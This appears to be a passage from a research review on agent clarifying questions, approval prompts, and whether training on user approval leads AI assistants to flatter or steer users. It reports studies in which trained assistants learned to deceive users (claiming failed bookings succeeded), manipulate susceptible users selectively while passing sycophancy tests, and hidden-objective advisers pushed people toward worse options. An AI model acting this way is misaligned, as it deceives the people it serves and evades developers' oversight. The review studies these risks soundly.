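The review covers open-ended work such as writing, coding and design but excludes systems that only carry out operations, so its findings may not apply to booking agents. Meta's Muse, for example, keeps lasting pages about each user, who can tell it to forget things, though TIME found that it may not forget them completely.

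Ram and colleagues also explain why neither remedy suits every gap. If the user doesn't care about a missing detail, a default is enough. If she has an answer she hasn't given, the agent can ask for it or offer a guess for her to confirm. If she hasn't decided yet, she needs options to react to. Most systems in the review used one method for every kind of gap.

### What asking and showing cost the user

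Researchers have measured how many interruptions occur and how long they take, as in the image study, but how much they bother people is less clear. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PrefIx*, simulated users who differed in how they liked an agent to behave, including how often they wanted it to ask for confirmation. Agents that adapted to these differences scored 7.6% higher on user experience on average, but language models played the users and gave the scores. Horvitz's formula needs a measure of how much an interruption bothers a real person in the middle of a presentation, and none of these studies provides one.

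Agents can also interrupt at the wrong point. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) observed people supervising agents that operated websites. One of the agents, Operator, asked for confirmation before sensitive actions such as placing an order, but people were frustrated that it had already chosen among several valid options without consulting them. For example, asking a user to approve a $320 payment is a poor substitute for asking which of two flights they want.

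Some users can't answer an agent's questions at all, though the evidence comes mainly from CoPref's small sweater study and from simulated users that researchers designed not to know the answers. Shome and colleagues add accounts from people using real products, one of whom described details so obvious to a person that the agent "doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it". Nobody has counted how often real customers of a booking agent face questions they can't answer.

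The wording of a question can shape the answer too. "Would you pay $40 more to avoid a connection?" draws attention to the price, while "Would you accept a connection to save $40?" treats the nonstop flight as normal. Lichtenstein and Slovic measured effects of this kind with bets, but none of the studies of clarifying agents measured them. The training method of Pranav M R and colleagues can't detect them, because its simulated users answer from a fixed description, so leading questions don't change their answers. Ram and colleagues observe that the options matter too, since a user who picks one of a system's candidates would have wanted something else if offered a different set. A developer could measure the effect of wording by asking two randomly chosen halves of its users the same question in different words.

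**Of the burdens that asking places on users, approving actions is the best measured.** In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group approved or refused every action. In another, a model allowed routine actions and referred the rest to the participant. A third group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and private data.

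| | Approve everything | Model screens first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, with set-up | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| All unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

People who wrote their own rules had the least protection. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which only postponed the decision, and then mostly said yes. The 67% approval rate is partly because anyone who had chosen "never" didn't see those prompts, which left more permissive people to answer them. But that can't explain why this group blocked less overall, because the 40% block rate includes actions that "never" rules stopped automatically. Perhaps people felt less need to check because they had already written rules. Yan also recruited some of this group later, without random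 assignment.

An approval doesn't show that someone failed to read the prompt. In the group that saw every action, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. But 35% of that group also let the agent read their bank transactions, as did 65% of those prompted under their own rules, and it is harder to believe that so many people wanted this. Yan recorded what people approved but not what they read, and nobody in the simulation stood to lose money or privacy.

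Some programmers approve their agents' actions without reading them, because they switch the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about coding agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, some of them among those 80, the prompts displayed a command but not its effect on the user's files. An AI travel agent would make the same mistake if it asked a traveler to approve "fare class K" without mentioning that she couldn't change the ticket. These reports can't show how often programmers let agents proceed without asking, but interviews and a survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) indicate that time and fatigue affect how closely software practitioners watch their agents.

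Users may approve a list of assumptions without checking it carefully, as they do with permission prompts. One PISTA user trusted the agent more because it showed its reasoning, so they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking its work. But PISTA users still missed nearly half of the requirements on average, so the work wasn't accurate enough to justify checking it less.

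## Whether training on user approval produces agents that steer users

When a user approves an agent's work without checking it, the approval may also become training data. Companies have good reason to train language models on thumbs-up ratings and similar signals, which users supply for free. In theory, an agent trained this way will change its users if that leads them to give higher ratings, as it did with Bob. But it might never learn to do this through ordinary training.

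### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues ran the first direct test on language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. In each round, the researchers trained the assistant to produce more replies like those in the highest-rated conversations and fewer like those in the lowest-rated ones. In each of four settings, they repeated this until ratings stopped rising.

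| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful habit the user wants to continue | To encourage the habit |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's politics | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |
| Booking help | Not mentioning that the booking software had failed | To claim success, stall, or put the user off the trip |
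| Advice on a first harmful act | The good mood of a user who goes ahead | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Only some of this is steering. In therapy talk and political questions, the assistant earns approval by endorsing what the user already wants. When it falsely reports that a flight is booked, it deceives her but doesn't change her preferences. It gains from changing her mind only when it talks her out of a trip it failed to book or persuades an undecided user to do something harmful. In the advice setting, the user rates the later conversation after she has acted, much as the altered Bob rates conspiracy content. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic.

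In another version of therapy talk, only a minority of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions implied that they were easily led. Even when this minority was 2% of users, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when the descriptions did not mention gullibility. An airline or regulator that sampled a few dozen conversations at random would probably miss such selective behaviour.

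Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data had little effect in the therapy-talk setting, even at 75% of the data. Having another model veto harmful conversations before training often helped, but none of the four versions was clearly best. In the booking setting, the veto stopped the assistant from claiming false successes, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

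Standard tests for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, often showed no change after training. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained assistant scored the same as the original model. Adding safety examples could improve its scores while it still encouraged harmful behaviour.

The experiment shows that training can produce such strategies when they are rewarded, even in a model that starts out well behaved. It can't show how often real people would reward them, because the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. It also tells us little about slow changes in taste. When Williams and colleagues rewarded the assistant over as many as ten steps, training became unstable, and they saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps.

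### What later work confirmed and qualified

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of the settings and trained 11 models, with susceptible users making up half of the examples. They measured the gap between how harmfully each model treated susceptible users and how harmfully it treated others. Larger models had a smaller gap in therapy talk (a rank correlation of −0.84 with size) but a larger one in the advice and political settings (0.81 and 0.72). They attribute the reversal to differences in how the settings were written. Therapy talk cast the model as a therapist and described the user's susceptibility outright, while in the other two settings the model had to infer it from the user's writing, which larger models can presumably do better.

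Their training method also gave rare behaviour less chance to spread. Suppose 2% of a model's replies are harmful and users rate those replies highest. Williams and colleagues trained on the ten best-rated of 160 conversations, so about three of the ten would be harmful. The newer method compares five replies to the same message, and only about one message in ten would get a harmful reply. Starting with a safe model therefore protects users more under the newer method.

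Meta has trained a model on the reactions of real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) predicted which of Meta AI's replies would receive a heart, a reaction users give to about one reply in a thousand. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to still be active a week later. They added this prediction to the training reward, alongside helpfulness and safety. In a live test, giving hearts a small weight in the reward raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%.

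The model's tone became more positive and bubbly, and over-optimised versions ended with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, although the paper's introduction describes both as maintained. This confirms that approval training changes how a model responds to real people, but not that it changes the people, who may simply have liked the warmer tone.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in commercial use, found that users often skip the thumbs-up button after a clarifying question and press it after a concrete answer. A model trained to predict thumbs-up ratings therefore gives long answers higher scores than questions. An assistant trained to maximise those scores might book the Chicago flight without asking about the airport, even when asking was worth the interruption.

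### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

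The update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update based on the trial results. The trial was badly suited to detecting sycophancy because it relied on ratings and usage, which a flattering model would raise.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when user trials look positive. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models before release.

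This is the clearest public case of user approval leading a company to release a worse product. It is weaker evidence about what made the product worse, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI's decision to release this version, made partly because users approved of it, also mattered.

### What users approved of in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgements with the model's, or lead her to act against her own values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next.

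Severe cases were rare. According to Anthropic, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort value judgements, and 1 in 6,000 to distort actions. Mild potential for each kind of distortion appeared in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations. Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at around 8%, and least common in those about software development, at under 1%. Another Claude model classified the conversations. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

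Most of these users asked the model to say who was right in a quarrel or to write a message to a partner, and they seldom objected to the result. In about 1 in 5,500 conversations, the user appeared to have acted against their own values, often by sending a message that Claude had drafted. Some of these users then wrote that they should have trusted their intuition. An agent that can send the message itself gives the user one less chance to reconsider.

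Sharma and colleagues examined how users rated such exchanges in a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received above-average approval. Approval was below average when users seemed to have acted on distorted value judgements or against their values, but above average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

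These figures come from comparing different conversations, so they don't show the same people changing their minds. The researchers also identified harmful actions partly by users' expressions of regret, so the low ratings are partly a result of how the category was defined. The finding about false beliefs is harder to dismiss. A user who doesn't know that an assistant has misled her has no reason to lower her rating, so a developer can't rely on ratings to discover the problem.

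The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the rise was due to the models, the users or the kinds of conversation people chose to rate. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has been declining across generations of its models.

### Personal data and long-term memory

Information about a user can help an assistant inform her or please her. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models short descriptions of invented users and had another model compare the replies with ones written without a description. If the descriptions made no difference, each kind of reply would win half the comparisons.

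On questions about personal advice, the personalised reply was more emotionally validating than the unpersonalised one 66% of the time, but more accepting of the user's view of the problem only 27% of the time. Personal details therefore made models more likely to challenge that view. For moral judgements, personal details made replies warmer but hardly affected how models assigned blame. In debates, the personalised reply was more open to the user's opinion 70% of the time. Adding neutral text irrelevant to the user had no such effect.

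Kelley and Riedl then tested one model over ten rounds of argument. A description of the user did not make the model give up its position significantly more often, but arguments drawn from the user's personal experience did. The same happened when a user's immediate wish conflicted with her long-term goal. A traveller saving for a house might therefore get sensible advice when she first asks about an upgrade, but the model might give in after she explains several times why she deserves one. The users were simulated. Arguments from experience may also have been more persuasive in themselves, so the effect may not come from the model's knowledge of the user.

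An agent's memory can carry a user's opinion from one conversation into the next. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models in two personal-agent programs that write their own notes about users. In each of 1,600 tasks, a simulated user made a claim in one chat, and the researchers then asked related questions in a new chat, where the agent had access only to its notes from the first. In one example, a user insisted that throwing belongings away is never right. When later asked for a decluttering guide for a client, the agent told the client to keep and catalogue everything.

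Later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% where it had not. Agents chose what to save, so some of this difference may arise because they saved claims they were already inclined to accept. But strongly instructing agents not to save claims lowered the rate to that of runs with no saved note, which suggests that the notes cause much of the difference. In 38.8% of runs, the note also gave the claim more authority than the user had given it. An agent could similarly record "Maybe somewhere warm?" as "prefers warm destinations."

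Newer models did much better. GPT-6-Sol relied on the claim in 13% to 15% of runs, depending on the program, compared with 53% to 71% for GPT-5.5. Even so, a saved note more than doubled the failure rate of newer models. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that memory systems produce more sycophancy than giving a model the full chat history, and that much of the increase comes from the step that extracts facts to remember. This is a reason for an assistant to keep each note about a preference together with the conversation in which the preference arose.

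### The rival explanation

A language model can learn to flatter users even if it gains nothing by changing their preferences. It learns from text in which people agree out of politeness, and the people who rate its replies may prefer agreement too. Training would then make the model more agreeable even if every user's preferences stayed fixed.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how this happens. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user with probability *p* before training, and agreement earns 1 more point of reward than correction. If *k* measures how hard training pushes towards higher reward, the probability after ideal training is

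*p*e^*k* ÷ (*p*e^*k* + 1 − *p*).

Imitation sets a model's initial odds of agreeing, and training multiplies those odds by an amount that depends on the raters' habits, represented by *k*. Agreement rises without anyone's preferences changing. A model that agrees 20% of the time at first will agree 40% of the time when *k* is 1 and 65% when *k* is 2. A model that starts at 1% reaches only 7% when *k* is 2.

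Shapira and colleagues checked the premise by using publicly available reward models, which predict human ratings, to score replies that agreed with a user's mistake and replies that corrected it. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the messages containing a mistake. Picking the best-scoring reply from a larger set made agreement more common for those messages and less common for the others. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions can share such a bias, so checking that they agree with one another may not remove it.

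This explanation accounts for most of the evidence from real products, including the GPT-4o update and Meta's heart reactions, and it fits the Claude users who asked for validation and received it. It also accounts for therapy talk, where the assistant learned which users liked encouragement and gave it to them. It doesn't explain the assistant that talked users out of trips or the one that persuaded undecided users to act, because both assistants gained when the user changed. These last two results come only from simulations. There is therefore strong evidence that approval training produces flattery, but it remains unproven that such training teaches deployed agents to reshape people's preferences.

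There is also some evidence that companies' training methods differ in how strongly they push agents to steer users. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, then used one of Anthropic's reward models to pick the best of up to 32 answers. This did not much change how common disempowering replies were, although raw user ratings were higher for disempowering conversations.

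The two explanations call for different remedies. If raters' habits are the cause, a developer can penalize the assistant for agreeing with users' mistakes, as Shapira and colleagues propose. That penalty would not stop an assistant from talking a traveller out of a trip, because that involves disagreeing with her.

### An experiment to separate the two

Experiments with deliberately biased advisers can't settle the matter, because their designers put the bias in. A better test would train three assistants from the same starting model, using simulated travellers who enjoy flattery and whose tastes can shift over a series of trips:

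- One assistant learns only by imitating example conversations, with no ratings.
- Another receives ratings based on the tastes each traveller had before the first trip.
- A third receives ratings based on the tastes she has after each trip.

The researchers would then compare each traveller's final tastes with those of an identical simulated traveller who had booked alone. Flattery by the first assistant would point to imitation, and any extra flattery by the second would point to raters' habits. If the third assistant changed travellers' tastes more than the second did, and in directions that raised its ratings, the reward for changing people would be the likely cause. The series should be long enough for a change in taste to raise the assistant's later ratings.

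A trial with people would need stand-ins, because real travellers can't return to their original tastes. A stand-in would be someone who ranked the same flights the same way as the traveller at the start, and who could rate each exchange without having seen the earlier ones. Stand-ins may enjoy flattery less when it is aimed at someone else, so the researchers would have to measure that difference separately. Some weeks after the last trip, each traveller would choose a flight on her own, without an assistant.

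## Whether users take an agent's choices for their own

The assistants in those simulations learned through training to steer users. An agent can also influence an undecided user just by recommending one option before she has looked at the other. If she later remembers the choice as her own, she has no reason to correct the agent, and it may store its own suggestion as her preference.

### A trial with 50 analysts

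The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial that Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin describe in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026). The trial tested the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter, as Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) explains.

Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to evaluate an advisory service at a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative's board wanted to know whether to expand the service or end it, and the test was whether it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%. The board had not defined productivity. Each analyst therefore had to make four choices, all with two defensible options:

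- whether to measure yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost
- whether to track how farms changed after enrolling, or compare enrolled farms with the others and adjust for their differences
- whether to estimate the effect on enrolled farms only or on the whole membership
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to large producers.

For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the strongest honest case for that option. It was not allowed to invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its position if the data clearly contradicted that position. The analysts were not told about the coin flips, and none guessed.

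Across the four analytical choices, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They were therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. The rate ranged from 81% for which farms to cover to 92% for the productivity measure, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

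KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent spoke first in 77% of decisions, so many analysts probably had no opinion for it to change. But even in the 38 cases where an analyst had already taken a side, 60% switched when the agent disagreed, compared with 6% when it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the material and writing a plan. When the agent argued against two parts of it, the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation."

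The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and uncertain. Of the analysts whose agent favoured expansion, 54% recommended it, compared with 36% of those whose agent opposed it. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 points, with p = 0.069, so a gap at least this large would arise about 7% of the time even if the agent's leaning made no difference. That misses the usual 5% standard, but with only 50 analysts, the trial could easily have missed a real effect of this size. The researchers attribute the smaller effect to how little judgement remained by then, because an analyst's estimate had either passed the board's threshold or fallen short of it.

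The agent may still have influenced the recommendation through the earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the leanings on the four analytical choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. A larger trial would have to confirm this, since patterns are easy to find after the fact in 50 cases.

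The design probably exaggerates what an ordinary agent would do, because the researchers told this agent to argue for a side. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and almost a third had two years' experience or less. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. None of this comes close to explaining the 72-point gap, but a different task could produce a much smaller gap.

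### What the agent did for the quality of the work

The analysts had good reasons to rely on the agent. Reviewers who did not know who had used it found serious errors of method or code in 3 of the 50 analyses done with the agent (6%) and in 6 of 11 done without it (55%). The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without it.

These 11 people had chosen to work alone, so they may have differed from the others in skill or care, and 11 is a small sample. But the comparison may help explain why following the agent could seem sensible. An analyst who watches it write cleaner code than they could may also trust it on what to measure, even though skill at coding is no guide to whether a cooperative should care more about land or costs.

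### How the analysts explained their choices

After the task, the analysts had to explain why they chose each option over the other, without being able to look back at the conversation. Most correctly remembered their choices. 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, while only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. On a separate question, 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed the agent on all four choices were about as confident as those who had resisted at least once (71 against 73 out of 100).

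The analysts' answers don't establish that they were deceiving themselves. They had to give their reasons, but not where those reasons came from. Someone who buys a car on a friend's advice will say that it is reliable and may not think to mention the friend. The analysts rated their ownership of the recommendation, where the agent's direct influence was uncertain, not of the four choices where its influence was large. An analyst who heard a good argument and accepted it could also fairly call the conclusion their own.

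The analysts' answers are still a poor record of the agent's influence. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. A developer who surveyed these analysts about their preferences would have collected a good deal of the agent's own reasoning.

### Advice that was worse by design

Both options in the analyst trial were defensible, so following the agent did no obvious harm. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested advisers that promoted options designed to be worse. PNAS published the study in September 2026 as *Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice*.

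In the experiment, 233 participants rated four options for decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. One option was best for the situation described. The others had recognisable faults, such as a subscription that was hard to cancel or, in the emotional scenarios, blaming oneself. Participants then talked with an AI adviser for at least ten turns and rated the options again.

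One adviser was neutral. Another had a hidden objective that awarded it 100 points if the participant ended up preferring a particular bad option, 50 for another bad option, and none for the best one. A third had the same objective and a set of established influence tactics. All three had the participant's personality profile.

Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises the results. The biased advisers raised the odds of preferring an inferior option roughly five to eight times. For someone who started with a 20% chance of preferring it, a fivefold increase in the odds would mean a chance of about 56%. The shift was as large as 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios and 20 in the emotional ones. Most participants still called these advisers helpful:

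| Adviser | Called helpful, financial | Called helpful, emotional |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.5% | 87.2% |
| Hidden objective | 86.8% | 86.5% |
| Hidden objective and influence tactics | 78.9% | 75.6% |

In the emotional scenarios, users rated the plain biased adviser almost as highly as the neutral one, so a company could not have told them apart from the ratings. The influence tactics lowered the ratings but did not reliably increase the effect on preferences. Clumsy manipulation may therefore be easier to detect than advice that simply favours the wrong option.

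Some participants did mention possible ulterior motives without being asked. The decisions were also hypothetical, so nobody had to wear the fitness tracker or repair the friendship. People might resist more when they have something to lose.

People's satisfaction also did not reflect how good their deals were in an Anthropic experiment where stronger and weaker agents made deals for people. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that people with the weaker agent got worse prices but rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06, compared with 4.05 for people with the stronger one. Nobody had steered them, but they could not see the better deals they had missed.

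### Persuaded, saving effort, or unaware of the source

People might follow an agent because its reasons convince them, or they might go along with it to save effort without weighing those reasons. They might also lose track of which ideas came from the agent, and so never think to question them.

The analyst trial can't distinguish persuasion from saving effort, and Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether analysts "were persuaded or went along". An analyst who had gone along without thinking, and then had to justify the choice, would probably have repeated the same arguments, having heard no others, so the repetition may not be a sign of persuasion. KIberblick reports that on 39% of decisions, analysts neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. That looks more like saving effort, although a good argument can convince someone at once.

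The clearest sign of deference would be an analyst recommending a policy because the agent favoured it, even though the analyst's own estimate did not support it. The agent's leaning raised the share of such mismatches by an estimated 23 percentage points, but this could well be chance (p = 0.110). A version of the trial in which the agent named an option without giving reasons would have been more informative, because the agent's influence should mostly disappear if analysts follow arguments but mostly remain if they are saving effort.

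*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between two virtual index funds and earned more for choosing well. One fund was cheaper at every investment amount, though this was hard to see at first. A chatbot that promoted the cheaper fund raised the share of good choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the more expensive fund lowered it by almost 30. There was no good reason to buy the more expensive fund, so sound arguments can't explain that drop. People may have believed bad arguments, or relied on the chatbot to avoid doing the arithmetic themselves.

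In one version of the same experiment, participants learned that the chatbot belonged to a bank with an interest in their choice, and it influenced them no less. This suggests that overlooking the source of an agent's advice is not the only reason people follow it. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes a similar result from experiments with more than 2,500 people, whose views on issues such as the death penalty moved towards the bias of a writing assistant. Neither warning them about the bias beforehand nor telling them about it afterwards prevented the shift.

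Losing track of the source therefore explains how people describe their choices better than it explains why they make them. People lose track of the source without AI too. In an experiment described in The Transmitter, researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The false prices affected both groups equally. The students admitted this, but most of the agents insisted they had relied on the property's features and their professional judgement.

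In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while doing a data-science task with an agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often gave up some progress to check the agent's work. These results support the effort explanation, but participants were not assigned to delegate more or less, so delegation may not have caused the invalid solutions.

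In the analyst trial, by contrast, experience and self-rated expertise did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). The two findings fit together if expertise mainly helps people find mistakes. An expert can spot an invalid calculation, but an agent that argues for one of two reasonable options hasn't made a mistake. Most choices that a personal assistant makes are between reasonable options.

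### How a suggestion becomes a recorded preference

Under all three explanations, an agent that infers preferences has the same problem as Maes and Kozierok's mail agent, which counted the suggestions a user approved as evidence of what she wanted.

Suppose an assistant doesn't know whether a traveller prefers to fly to meetings the evening before or the same morning. It gives each a probability of 50%, flips a coin and suggests an evening flight. She has no preference, so she accepts. The assistant interprets her acceptance with the noisy-choice model, using the earlier example's values (a β of 0.2 and a difference of 10 between the two flights). That multiplies the odds that she prefers evenings by about 7.4 (e²), raising the assistant's estimate from 50% to 88%.

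Based on that estimate, the assistant suggests an evening flight for the next trip. She accepts again, and the estimate rises to 98%. If the assistant acts without asking once its estimate reaches 95%, it books an evening flight for the third trip by itself. She doesn't complain, the assistant counts her silence as another choice, and her profile now lists a preference for evening flights with 99.8% confidence. If the coin had landed the other way, the same traveller could have had the opposite profile. If she accepts suggestions at the analysts' rate of 86%, she has a 74% chance (0.86²) of accepting both of the first two.

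The assistant made the same kind of error as the agent that overlooked the employer's rule. The traveller would have accepted either flight, so the estimate should have stayed at 50%.

Acceptances are somewhat more informative when people do have preferences. Among analysts who had already taken a side, 94% kept to it when the agent agreed, and 60% gave way when it disagreed. If travellers behaved the same way, 94% of those who prefer evenings would accept an evening flight, as would 60% of those who prefer mornings. Each acceptance should then multiply the odds that a traveller prefers evenings by 0.94 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.57, instead of 7.4.

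| Suggestions accepted | Estimate if the agent ignores its influence | Estimate if it allows for it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 88% | 61% |
| 2 | 98% | 71% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 79% |

An assistant that allowed for its own influence would need seven acceptances instead of two to become 95% sure. The difference matters most to someone who prefers mornings when the coin lands on evenings. She has a 36% chance (0.6²) of accepting evenings twice, after which the careless assistant stops consulting her.

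A refusal is much stronger evidence than an acceptance. Only 6% of those who prefer evenings would turn down an evening flight, compared with 40% of those who prefer mornings. One refusal should therefore lower the estimated chance that she prefers evenings from 50% to 13%, almost as far as if she had picked a morning flight without any prompting. These numbers come from a few dozen decisions about farm data, and real travellers may be harder or easier to sway. Repeated acceptances are also not independent, since people form habits. But whenever people are more likely to accept a suggestion than to choose the same thing on their own, an acceptance is weaker evidence than the standard formula implies.

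To make this correction, the assistant has to record whether it suggested the flight, because an ordinary booking history doesn't contain that information. Ellis and Huang found that people's past choices predict their later ones well, but their participants made those past choices before an agent was involved, which wouldn't be true of a year of bookings through an assistant.

*Alignment Tampering* describes a related loop in language model training. People compare answers the model produced, and the data record which answer they preferred but not why. If the biased answers are also better written, training can strengthen the bias.

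Real assistants are unlikely to choose at random, which could make the loop worse across many users. When the researchers ran their agent without assigning it a leaning, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. An assistant that favoured evening flights as consistently would suggest them to everybody. Its developer could then conclude from millions of profiles that travellers prefer evenings, and make evening flights the default. IT之家 reports that Herdağdelen and colleagues warn of such a "false consensus" among teams that use the same model.

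### Would the user correct a wrong profile?

The traveller could break the loop by reading her profile and deleting the line about evening flights. But she would have to recognise the line as wrong, which may be hard if she has taken evening flights all year and never had a strong view about when to fly.

In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026), twelve people in the United Kingdom helped design agents to represent their preferences about home energy, such as when to charge an electric car. They had far more control over their profiles than most users get. Fell chose the topic partly because few people have settled views on it, which makes it hard to tell whether an agent represents a preference or helps form one.

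Each participant first answered a survey about their values, personality, home and attitudes. A language model turned the answers into a written description. In an interview scheduled for an hour, the participant corrected the description, tested the agent's answers and refined the description further. Later, the participant and the agent separately answered the same questions about five energy scenarios.

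Most participants came to feel that their agent represented them well, and some felt it expressed their preferences better than they could. But when the people and agents answered separately, their answers matched only in part. The agents were more decisive and abstract than the people, and resembled one another much more than the people did. Fell calls co-design a possible "overtrust engine", because taking part can increase people's trust in an agent while hiding the ways it misrepresents them.

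The study had 12 participants and no comparison group that received an agent without helping to design it, so it can't show that taking part caused the trust. Some of the mismatch may also come from the participants. If they had no settled view about power interruptions, they might have answered differently a few weeks later. The agents would then look worse than they were, but participants who recognised a description as accurate would also have had no settled view to check it against.

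At first, all of Fell's participants wanted an agent that would advise them and act only with explicit permission, and some expected to give it more independence as it earned their trust. In the flight example, this growing trust makes the error permanent. The traveller trusts the assistant because its guesses keep matching what she does, even though the match comes from her accepting those guesses.

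Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents present the best case for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. Asking first would also improve the profile, since an answer she gives before hearing a suggestion is better evidence of her preference than her agreement afterwards. If she has no answer, the assistant can leave the preference blank. It could also show her an unranked list of flights every few trips and give her choices from those lists more weight than the suggestions she accepted. After a year of evening flights, even those choices may reflect a habit that the assistant started, and whether it should respect that habit is partly a moral question.

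## Which changes in what a person wants are acceptable

Carroll and colleagues also describe a simpler case involving Alice, whose assistant soothed away her worries about her health. She asks the assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. Even if nobody has steered her, the assistant must go against one of her two requests.

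The argument for obeying the earlier request is that she expected to make the later one. She wanted a helper who would refuse it, so one who gives in the first time she asks is no use to her. The economist Thomas Schelling studied people who recruit others to hold them to their own rules, and Carroll and colleagues compare AI assistants to such enforcers. An assistant could do this more reliably than most friends, provided that she can't switch it off. But her earlier request had no end date and no exceptions. She may have made it during a health scare that her doctor has since dismissed, and an assistant that always obeyed it would still apply it to every meal.

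The later request comes from the person who will eat the food, which is a good reason to follow it. But if the assistant always follows it, the first request has no effect, because the person can override it whenever they have a craving.

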